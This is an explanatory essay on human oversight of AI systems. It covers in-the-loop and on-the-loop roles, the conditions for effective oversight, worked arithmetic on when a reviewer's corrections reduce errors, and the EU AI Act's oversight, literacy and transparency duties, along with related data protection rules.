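# Human oversight of AI and what users must understand about a model's capacities

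## What human oversight is and when it works

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person monitors an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Lawmakers and companies rely on it to catch errors that remain after testing. For example, a welfare office may let software propose who receives a benefit on condition that an official can overrule it, and a hospital may let software mark suspicious areas on a scan that a radiologist also reads. The problem is older than current AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points to decades of research on people who supervise automation in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. The paper adds that present systems are harder to supervise because of their scale and opacity, and that some of them act on their own over many steps.

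Much of what people now oversee is the output of language models. A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It can answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code by repeating that prediction. Its sentences are fluent whether or not they are true, so a wrong answer often looks much like a right one.

A chatbot is a product that lets users converse with such a model by typing or speaking. Developers usually train the model further so that it follows instructions and keeps to a certain tone. The model's replies have no effect until somebody believes them, copies them or acts on them.

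An agent is an AI system, today usually built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. It uses software tools to search the web, edit files, run programs or send messages, and it uses each result to help choose the next step. Its errors can therefore do damage before anyone has read any of its output.

### Who oversees

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define oversight as supervision by at least one natural person, who typically has the authority to influence how the system operates or what effects it has. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, adds a step between watching and intervening, in which the human operator evaluates the system's decisions. Gaube and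 colleagues define oversight more narrowly, as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to designate people, train them and give them a place in its structure.

Two further terms come from the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a software company sells a welfare office a model that recommends benefit decisions, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer. The assigned overseer is the official the office has told to watch the model and given the power to overrule it. An ordinary user is anyone who works with the output, whether or not they have that duty.

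One person can be both user and overseer. Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer, where people work with the AI system, from an oversight layer, where people watch that work and step in. In their example, software searches brain scans for bleeding. The radiologists who read its flags belong to the task layer. A senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for a decline in the software's accuracy belong to the oversight layer. These layers describe roles, so a radiologist who notices a false alarm and overrides it is overseeing the software at that moment. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight. Systemic oversight looks at patterns over many cases and leads to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

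The user of a chatbot fits awkwardly into this scheme. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, notes that private end-users have no duty of oversight under the AI Act, and says that patients who use a mental health chatbot do not count as oversight personnel. That is reasonable as a statement about assigned duties, since nobody has trained these patients or asked them to supervise anything. But somebody has to notice when a particular answer is wrong, and the user is often the only person overseeing the system in real time. Staff at the provider may study samples and statistics and improve the next version of the model, but they do not normally read an answer before the user acts on it. The same is true when an office worker asks a chatbot to summarise a contract and forwards the summary.

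A useful definition of "overseer" therefore includes anyone who sees a system's output and can reject it, whether or not an organisation has assigned them the task. In the seminar report, the computer scientist Motahhare Eslami describes a related idea, "everyday oversight", in which users investigate, document and publicise the failures of algorithms. This is more public and collective than a person checking an answer on their own screen.

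### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers use the phrases human "in the loop" and human "on the loop" loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process would produce no decision if she did nothing. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent, change or override them.

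On an older scale of automation levels, a computer at level 5 carries out a suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts unless stopped. On the scale, this is just one more step up in machine authority, but the human's causal role changes in kind, from authorizing the action to being able to block it.

In an invented welfare office, a model recommends, for each claim, whether to grant a benefit and how much to pay. The signing officer is in the loop, which means she sees every recommendation and no letter goes out until she signs it. The monitoring officer, who is on the loop, watches a stream of decisions that go out at the end of the day unless he stops them. If both fell ill for a week and nobody replaced them, the signing officer's claims would pile up and no claimant would hear anything, while the monitoring officer's decisions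 would go out as usual, errors included.

Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as "in the loop" however routine it has become, because the letter depends on it. By contrast, a monitoring officer who examines a decision and lets it pass makes no causal difference to that decision. His attention is still useful because he would have stopped a defective letter, and Baum and Laux think that much of effective oversight consists of watching without intervening in this way.

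Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop also depends on how the process is defined. Baum and Laux take the example of a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. Similarly, the signing officer is part of the process if it is defined as the award of benefits, but if it covers only the production of recommendations, she stands outside it and can overrule the result. Saying that there is a human in the loop is therefore not very informative unless the process is specified.

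On-the-loop oversight can take several forms, depending on when it happens. The monitoring officer who stops a letter before it leaves acts synchronously, even if the letter has waited all day, because he intervenes before the decision takes effect. If he reviewed last month's decisions and asked for changes to the model, his oversight would be asynchronous and would help only later claimants. He could also set a rule in advance that the model may never refuse a claim from someone with a disability without referring it to an official, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory control. They expect this form to matter more for agents, which may act too fast and too opaquely for anyone to react, but they leave that case for later work.

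According to Baum and Laux, a person on the loop provides oversight only if they are systematically prepared for the role and able to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. They interpret Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, in the same way. It follows that a person in the loop who clicks "approve" on every case without judgement oversees nothing, and lets through the same errors as a person on the loop who never looks at the screen.

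A signing officer who reads each file and refuses the bad ones does what oversight is for, so it seems odd to say that oversight is always an on-the-loop role. Baum and Laux answer that she holds two conflicting roles, because as signatory she keeps the process running, while as overseer she ought to keep a critical distance from it. They propose adding an independent reviewer at a higher level, or designing the system to display disagreements between her judgement and independent benchmarks. Neither remedy is available to someone alone with a chatbot, who asks the question, wants the answer and is the only person in a position to doubt it.

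A person's causal role in a decision also does not determine how independently she thinks. Baum and Laux contrast a judge, who can weigh a risk score against her own view of the case, with a hospital clinician who has used an early-warning system for so long that its predictions have shaped his sense of which patients are in danger. The clinician can still override an alert, but he judges the system partly by standards he learned from it.

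### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be mitigating risk. From this they derive four conditions that a person in the right position must meet to catch errors: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The best way to see what each condition contributes is to imagine it missing while the other three remain. Real failures seldom involve only one missing condition, so the welfare office example is useful again here.

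**Causal power** means that the overseer can take some action that would actually change the system or its effects. Suppose the monitoring officer spots a wrongful refusal, is alert and wants to prevent it, but his "stop" button only sends a request to a mailbox that nobody opens. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option. The EDPS gives a real case from 2020, when Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Access to information was also limited, and when the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, it was asked to sign non-disclosure agreements.

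**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to do the job: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would bring about. If the stop button now works but the officer's screen shows only "refuse" and a reference number, without the claimant's file, he can stop any decision but can't tell which ones he should stop. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 were similar. A control system unexpectedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots hesitated or struggled to override it. According to the EDPS, they had too little training and too little information about the system.

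**Self-control** is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through. It is the hardest of the four to isolate, because a person who loses it usually loses track of the situation too. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. She could have taken control of the car, but she was not looking at the road, so she lacked epistemic access, and one may also question her intentions. A clearer case is an exhausted officer who has approved three hundred claims in a row, sees that the next one is wrong and means to stop it, but presses "approve" before he can stop himself. Sterz and colleagues would not blame all such failures on the individual. If a job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the job's design makes the oversight ineffective.

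An overseer has **fitting intentions** when they mean to reduce risks, with due regard to the other interests at stake. The clearest real example of their absence is Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments that ran from 2016 to 2019. It matched tax data against the incomes that claimants had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. According to the EDPS, staff had the power and understanding, in theory, to override a notice. But their managers set targets for the number of notices, and many employees passed them on without proper review. Overseers can lack fitting intentions without bearing anyone ill will. The EDPS also reports a study in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. The participants showed no preference for recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias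 over those from a system without that design, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list. A competent overseer knows what to do and can do it, so they regard competence as something that helps a person meet the conditions rather than as a fifth condition. They also observe that causal power, knowledge and self-control are together what many philosophers require for moral responsibility, and conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. So giving an official a title and a stop button that doesn't work does not make her responsible for the errors, even if her job description says she is. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it.

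### Are the conditions necessary and sufficient?

Sterz and colleagues themselves raise the first difficulty for the "only if" half of their "if and only if" claim. In their example, a worker sees a factory robot about to injure a colleague and hits the stop button by reflex. They regard this as a real decision made in a split second, so the worker had self-control. In a footnote, they acknowledge that someone might deny this, which would mean that an effective overseer lacked one of the conditions. They offer to loosen the definition from what the person "can" decide to what she "could" decide.

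Luck raises a similar difficulty, because an officer who rejects claims at random will sometimes reject a wrong recommendation. But Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, understand effective oversight as oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using a system, which random rejection does not do. An officer who checks carefully only because she fears for her job still intends to find the errors, so she is not a counterexample either.

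A better objection is that no single person needs to meet all four conditions. In a hospital, the radiologist may notice that the software keeps missing one kind of bleeding but have no power to change it, while the vendor's engineer could change it but would never have noticed the problem. If the radiologist reports the problem to the engineer, oversight works, though neither could do it alone. Gaube and colleagues include this in their definition, saying that oversight often works within distributed structures. So the four conditions are plausibly necessary for reliable oversight as a whole. Requiring every individual to meet all of them would be too strict, except when one person is responsible for all the oversight, as a chatbot user is.

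Whether the conditions are jointly sufficient depends on how one reads the words "sufficient" and "fitting" in the definitions. If the overseer's knowledge counts as sufficient only when it enables her to avert the risk, the conditions guarantee success, but only because the definition already includes it. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness on the grounds that a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts of knowledge and power, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They leave open how much is enough in a given context.

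On an ordinary reading of the conditions, all of them can be met and oversight can still fail. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in computer science and psychology to oversee a language model that had graded student tests. The participants knew the subject, had the sample solution and could change the points awarded, but they had only 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating. Sterz and colleagues would fairly describe this as time pressure undermining epistemic access, but a manager with a checklist of power, information, alertness and good will could easily miss the problem.

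In a 1983 passage that the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. In such cases the operator can at most judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Harm may also come before anyone can intervene. For example, if software singles out the wrong person for arrest, releasing them after a human check does not undo the arrest.

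### The arithmetic of review

The four conditions describe the overseer, but meeting them does not guarantee that her review improves the decisions. The following arithmetic, which uses invented numbers, shows why.

A model recommends benefit decisions and errs in 10% of cases. The officer who signs the decisions rejects 40% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, and accepts the rest. When she rejects a recommendation, she decides the case afresh, and 20% of these new decisions are wrong.

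Out of 1,000 claims, the model gets 100 wrong. The officer accepts 60 of these and rejects 40, correcting 32 and getting 8 wrong. She also rejects 45 of the model's 900 correct recommendations and decides 9 of those cases wrongly. That leaves 60 + 8 + 9 = 77 wrong decisions, or 7.7%, which is 23% fewer than the model would make alone.

If she instead rejects only 10% of the wrong recommendations and nothing else changes, she lets 90 errors pass, fails to repair 2 of the 10 she rejects, and still introduces 9 of her own. The result is 101 wrong decisions, or 10.1%, slightly worse than no review.

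In general, write *e* for the model's error rate, *d* for the share of wrong recommendations that the overseer rejects, *f* for the share of right recommendations that she rejects, and *w* for the share of her replacements that are wrong. The final error rate *E* is

*E* = *e*(1 − *d*) + *w*[*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*]

The first term counts the errors she lets through, the second the errors among her replacements. Review lowers the error rate only if the errors she repairs outnumber those she introduces, that is, if

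*ed*(1 − *w*) > (1 − *e*)*fw*

With the numbers above, the two sides are equal when *d* is 11.25%. An officer who detects fewer than about one in nine wrong recommendations does more harm than good, even though she rejects only one in twenty right ones. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking it oneself, lowers *d* and so moves a reviewer closer to that threshold.

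The break-even point moves with the quality of the model. The table keeps *f* at 5% and *w* at 20%.

| Model's error rate | Wrong recommendations rejected | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 10.1% |
| 2% | 40% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 40% | 21.1% |

The officer who improved on a model with 10% errors makes a model with 2% errors slightly worse. The second model makes so few errors that she rejects more right recommendations than wrong ones, and she would have to reject more than 61% of the wrong ones to improve on it. With the bad model she helps a great deal, but a fifth of the decisions are still wrong. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly, as this one does, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises the organisation not to put it into production until it has dealt with the risks.

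Telling the officer to be more suspicious can make decisions worse. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, the task of telling a signal from noise. In such tasks, a person who raises the alarm more readily catches more real errors but also raises more false alarms. If *d* rises from 40% to 60% but *f* rises from 5% to 20%, the officer catches 50% more errors, yet the final error rate goes up from 7.7% to 8.8% and claimants are worse off. She needs to get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, which requires knowing where the model tends to fail.

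The formula counts all errors alike, although refusing a benefit to someone with no other income is far worse than overpaying someone by a few euros. An officer who catches mainly the grave errors may be worth having even with an overall error rate of 10.1%. The formula also assumes that she errs equally often on the cases the model got right and on those it got wrong, but the cases it got wrong may well be harder. Finally, it assumes that she reassesses the case after rejecting a recommendation. If the decision is yes or no and she merely reverses it, every rejection of a right recommendation produces an error. The officer who rejects 40% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones then has an overall error rate of 10.5%, which is worse than the model alone.

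How often an overseer intervenes is little guide to any of this. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if an AI system is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, their joint accuracy can be anywhere between 33.3% and 100%, depending on which recommendations they override. The welfare officer in the first example rejects 85 of 1,000 recommendations. The final error rate would have been 3.2% if all 85 had been wrong and 11.7% if all 85 had been right. The EDPS checklist names both override frequency and error detection rate as possible measures of oversight. An organisation can get override frequency from its logs, but it can't calculate the error detection rate without knowing which recommendations were wrong.

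## What the law requires an overseer to understand

To catch a model's errors without also rejecting its correct answers, an overseer has to know where the model tends to fail. The EU AI Act addresses this knowledge in its rules on oversight, which apply to high-risk systems. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended it in July 2026. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because its purpose is on a list that covers areas such as education, credit scoring and public services. The welfare office's model would fall under public services.

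### The five abilities in Article 14

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 4, the provider must supply the system so that the people assigned to oversight "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things.

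Under point (a), overseers must be able to properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance. In the welfare office, the officer might need to know that the model handles salaried claimants well and self-employed ones badly. She should also be able to notice if refusals suddenly double.

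Point (b) requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, meaning that they may rely too much on the system's output. This applies especially where the system makes recommendations to a human who decides, as it does for the signing officer. Point (c) requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows a score of 0.7, the officer has to know whether it means a 70% chance that the claimant is entitled to the benefit or something else.

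The last two points are about action. Under (d), the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under (e), she must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Of the four conditions for effective oversight, the list covers epistemic access and causal power well. It addresses self-control only through awareness of bias, and it leaves out intentions. A caseworker whose manager has set a quota for refusals could have all five abilities and still let wrongful refusals through.

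In one case, Article 14 requires a specific human check as well as the means to carry it out. When a remote biometric identification system identifies someone, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

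### From "fully" to "properly"

Under point (a) of the European Commission's April 2021 proposal, overseers were to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of the system. The adopted text replaces "fully" with "properly" and adds "relevant".

Read literally, the proposal required the impossible for large language models, which even their developers do not fully understand. Either nobody could have lawfully overseen such a system, or courts would have had to interpret "fully" as meaning less than it does. The new wording requires overseers to understand only what is relevant to their task. A welfare officer must know about the model's trouble with self-employed claimants, but not how well it writes poetry.

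The older wording would have helped people harmed by a decision, though, because their lawyers could have argued that an officer's ignorance of any serious weakness was a breach. Under the adopted text, the lawyers must also show that the weakness was relevant and that a proper understanding would have included it. The practical difference is probably modest, since the 2021 text also limited the requirement to what was appropriate in the circumstances.

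Neither version specifies how much understanding is enough. The EU expects part of the answer to come from harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that help companies comply with a law. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of Article 14, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that the standards bodies had not yet published any for this purpose, and doubt that standards will resolve all the difficult normative questions.

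### How the knowledge is supposed to reach the overseer

The officer cannot work out the model's weaknesses from her screen, so *Article 13* obliges the provider to supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. They must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the provider has measured and the deployer can expect, and any known circumstances that may affect that accuracy. They must also cover foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific groups of people. Finally, they must describe the oversight measures and any aids for interpreting the output.

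Knowing where a model's errors occur is more useful to an overseer than knowing its overall error rate. An officer who knows only that the model errs in 10% of cases can't tell which files to open, but she can if she also knows that the errors are concentrated among claimants with irregular income. The Act requires providers to report such circumstances if they know of them, but leaves some room for judgement about when figures for particular groups are appropriate.

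These instructions are addressed to the deployer, here the welfare office as an organisation, and the officer may never see them. *Article 26* is meant to address this. The deployer must use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months in most cases.

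Article 26 requires no examination or minimum hours of training, and it expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart can show who holds the role and whom they report to, but not whether the officer has heard of the self-employed claimants.

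### AI literacy after the 2026 amendment

Article 4 of the Act applies more widely, to the providers and deployers of all AI systems, including a company whose staff use a chatbot for routine office work. The original wording, which the website Agent Liability EU quotes in full, required them to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate or use AI on their behalf.

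The amended article requires providers and deployers to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual. Under both versions, they must take account of people's technical knowledge, experience and training, and of the context in which they will use the system. The new text also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of compliance and the European Artificial Intelligence Board to adopt recommendations with common objectives.

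The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals, which set out the reasons for the law, that a strict literacy duty did not suit every kind of provider and deployer and especially burdened smaller enterprises. AI Campus, in *EU AI Act* (2026), welcomes the change as pragmatic and stresses that literacy measures remain mandatory.

The change is smaller than it may look, because the words "to their best extent" in the old text already required companies only to make an effort, not to guarantee a result. The new text drops the target of that effort, which was a sufficient level of literacy. Suppose a firm shows its employees a one-hour video, and they keep forwarding chatbot summaries they haven't checked. Under the old text, an authority could have asked whether the video produced a sufficient level of literacy. Now the firm can answer that it supported the development of literacy,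 and the authority has less to measure that claim against.

Articles 14 and 26 are unchanged. An employer can't use the softer Article 4 to excuse an incompetent overseer of a hiring system, because Article 26 still requires the necessary competence. Employees who use ordinary chatbots lose out, because Article 4 was the only provision in the Act that dealt with their understanding.

### What a chatbot must disclose

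Someone who uses a chatbot at home has a different protection under Article 50, which requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI. The provider must tell them clearly, no later than the first interaction. It need not do so if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026.

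The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the duty covers AI systems built for a genuine two-way exchange in which they communicate directly with a person. Providers should interpret the exception for obvious cases narrowly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The duty's stated purpose is to let people make informed decisions about the interaction and judge how far to trust the content.

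The disclosure seems unlikely to achieve much of that calibration. Learning that she is talking to an AI system tells a user something about its nature, but not whether it is reliable on drug doses, invents court cases, or reads long contracts to the end. Most people who open a well-known chatbot already know that it is AI, and Article 50 does not require anyone to tell them about its errors.

The omission follows from how the legislators conceived of transparency. *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025) quotes recital 27 of the Act, under which people who interact with an AI system should be aware that they are doing so, and deployers should learn about its capabilities and limitations. A private user belongs only to the first group.

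Article 50 also requires deployers to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless someone holds editorial responsibility for it and it has undergone human review or editorial control. The European Commission interprets human review unusually concretely, as a deliberate examination of the substance by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, so checking the spelling does not count. The standard was written for publishers and does not bind benefits officials, but an official who approved a benefit refusal after a glance at the form would fail it.

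### Everyday chatbot use is mostly not high-risk

Office workers usually ask a chatbot to draft, summarise or explain something, and none of these tasks in itself makes a system high-risk. Classification depends on the system's purpose and context of use. The IAPP contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Laux and Ruschemeier report the Commission's estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

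A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must then cooperate and tell the company about known limitations and failure modes. That duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A clause in the terms of use can therefore deny the new provider this information when it needs it most. The original provider can reply that it never tested its chatbot on job applications and shouldn't have to answer for that use.

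Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses a system in a personal, non-professional activity. A patient who consults a chatbot at home therefore has no duty to oversee it.

The best defence of these limits is that they keep the duty of oversight proportionate to the risk. Most companies in the EU are small or medium-sized. If every deployer had to appoint a trained overseer, a bakery that uses a chatbot to draft emails would have the same duty as a bank that uses one to score loans, even though a bad email does little harm. Imposing a legal duty of oversight on the patient would be even odder.

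This is a convincing argument against burdening users and small firms, but a much weaker one against requiring the provider to tell users what its chatbot does unreliably, since the provider could write that information once for everyone. The Act requires documentation from companies that develop general-purpose models, but according to the European Commission, this documentation goes to authorities and to other companies that build on the models.

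### The main duties do not apply yet

The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their listed purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products and their safety components. The general starting date for high-risk duties was 2 August 2026 until an amendment changed it. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS (2026).

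Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully placed one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can generally keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could thus remain in use for years without anyone having to enable its overseers to understand it.

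The European Parliament and Council justify the delay by pointing out that standards and national authorities were not ready. Companies would have had to guess what compliance meant, at considerable cost, and authorities in different countries might have judged the same system differently. This is a good reason to delay technical requirements such as accuracy metrics, but a weaker reason to delay Article 26, because a welfare office needs no European standard to train an official, give her time to read the files and let her overrule the software.

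### The means to understand, without proof of understanding

Article 14 leaves another gap, which will remain after 2028. Overseers must be "enabled" to understand the system, but nothing in Articles 13, 14 or 26 requires them to show that they do. Even if the provider delivers an excellent manual and the deployer holds a training course, the officer could still believe that the model is equally good at every kind of claim.

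One defence of the wording is that a law should regulate what the party it binds can control. The provider decides what the manual and the screen contain, but it cannot control whether an official in another organisation reads the manual or pays attention during training. Product safety law similarly requires a chainsaw's maker to warn buyers but not to test them. Testing every overseer of every high-risk system would also cost money, which would burden small deployers most.

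The defence is stronger for providers than for deployers, who choose the overseers and can find out what they know. Article 26 already requires deployers to do more than enable overseers to understand the system. They must assign people who have the necessary competence, so they are in breach if an overseer plainly misunderstands the system. But as long as nobody has to test overseers, such a misunderstanding will be discovered only after something has gone wrong, if at all.

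Laux and Ruschemeier think the law requires more than a literal reading of "enabled" suggests. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and Laux and Ruschemeier treat effectiveness as the legal standard. On their reading, the requirement is meaningless if a provider never checks whether its measures worked. This interpretation is plausible, but their study of automation bias shows how hard it would be for a court to apply.

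### Awareness of bias as a legal duty

Article 14 names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier provision of EU law that names a cognitive bias. Automation bias was well documented in aviation long before language models, and it is the only cognitive bias named in the Act. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. The legislative history does little to explain this choice. An opinion of the European Parliament warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, and cited experiments showing that AI can gain more autonomy than the supporting role its designers intended. The final recitals do not include that warning.

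Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act places the duty to enable awareness of automation bias on the provider alone, even though many of the causes are outside the provider's control. Tiredness, workload, lack of training, the complexity of the task and the design of the interface can all contribute. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, and the deployer controls most of the rest. They try to close this gap by reading Article 26 together with Article 14. They argue that if the legislators considered the bias important enough to name, the training and support that deployers owe their overseers should cover it.

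Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will try to comply by adding a warning to the manual, and they argue for measures that actually make the bias less likely. They borrow some ideas from efforts against implicit bias in American courts, such as reminders in the work interface, slower decisions and records that could reveal a pattern. A lighter workload might also help without raising awareness, so they think a duty confined to awareness is too narrow.

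A provider that fears a fine for automation bias has reason to design its system so that overseers reject too many of its recommendations. The Act does not mention the opposite bias, against the system's output, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have accepted some human error so that humans would keep making the decisions. Some of that error would harm claimants, because overseers would reject more recommendations, including correct ones.

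A claimant would struggle to prove that an officer followed the model blindly. A single approval is almost no evidence of this, because a careful officer would also approve most of the model's recommendations. Showing a bias normally takes many decisions or an experiment, and re-enacting the office's work afterwards would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine what the overseers were told and check time stamps for signs of inattention. Time stamps showing three hundred approvals at four seconds each would be fairly good evidence that an officer was not paying attention.

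Even then, the expert has to know which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from hiring that Langer, Baum and Schlicker had also discussed. A provider states that its system treats groups fairly if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. From ten women and ten men, the system picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 30% and the men's is 40%, so the ratio is 75% and the result fails the test. But picking one more woman would have made the rates equal, so a recruiter might reasonably judge the selection fair, and EU non-discrimination law doesn't bind her to the provider's threshold. People can therefore disagree about whether the output was an error, and so about whether accepting it was automation bias.

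Laux and Ruschemeier also object to how the Act classifies systems. Under Article 6(3), a system used in a listed area can be exempted from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. The provider decides whether the system qualifies. But a system meant only to support a person may still steer her decision. Once the provider has exempted the system, Article 14 and its duty of awareness no longer apply.

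They propose that harmonised standards should refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. Testing a given oversight arrangement would provide the best evidence, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would require such costly testing for every high-risk system.

### Human review in data protection law

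The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to many of the same decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. When the GDPR allows such a decision based on a contract or consent, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result.

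The requirement that human intervention under Article 22 be "meaningful" comes from guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, not from the article itself. The guidelines require oversight to be more than a token gesture and to be carried out by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. These conditions imply that the reviewer understands the case, but they are much less clear on whether she understands the system.

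In its *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice examined the software's influence on the final decision. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the ruling means that a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on an earlier automated score, even though a person has the formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a deployer could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. This would happen, for example, if a trained loan officer knew about automation bias but relied on the score to decide nearly every application.

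The United Kingdom rewrote its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act does not require the person involved to understand the output, though a regulator or court could well treat a reviewer's failure to understand it as a sign that her involvement was not meaningful. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

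California's rules on automated decision-making technology, which the state's privacy regulator completed in September 2025, are more explicit. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. To count as human involvement under the rules, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If any of these is missing, the technology counts as replacing the human decision, and the business must give people the notices and rights that the rules require for such decisions.

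California requires the reviewer to understand the output. Businesses have a reason to care, because review by someone who can't interpret the output no longer exempts the system from the rules. The knowledge required is still narrower than in Article 14. A recruiter may know that a score of 80 means "recommended for interview" but not that the model marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, so she could interpret the score correctly and still miss the error.

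### False comfort and misplaced blame

All these laws assume that a suitable person in the right place will make automated decisions safer. In its 2025 report on human oversight, the EDPS lists assumptions of this kind that it considers flawed. It says the report is not a legal interpretation, but several of these assumptions are directly relevant to what the law can achieve.

Designers may assume that a system will operate only under the conditions for which they built it, or that it will hand unusual cases to a person. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the driver died. A welfare model may likewise fail to detect that a claimant's records contradict each other, and if it has no mechanism for referring such cases, it will produce a recommendation anyway. The overseer then has to spot the unusual case herself, which requires the understanding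 that Article 14 describes.

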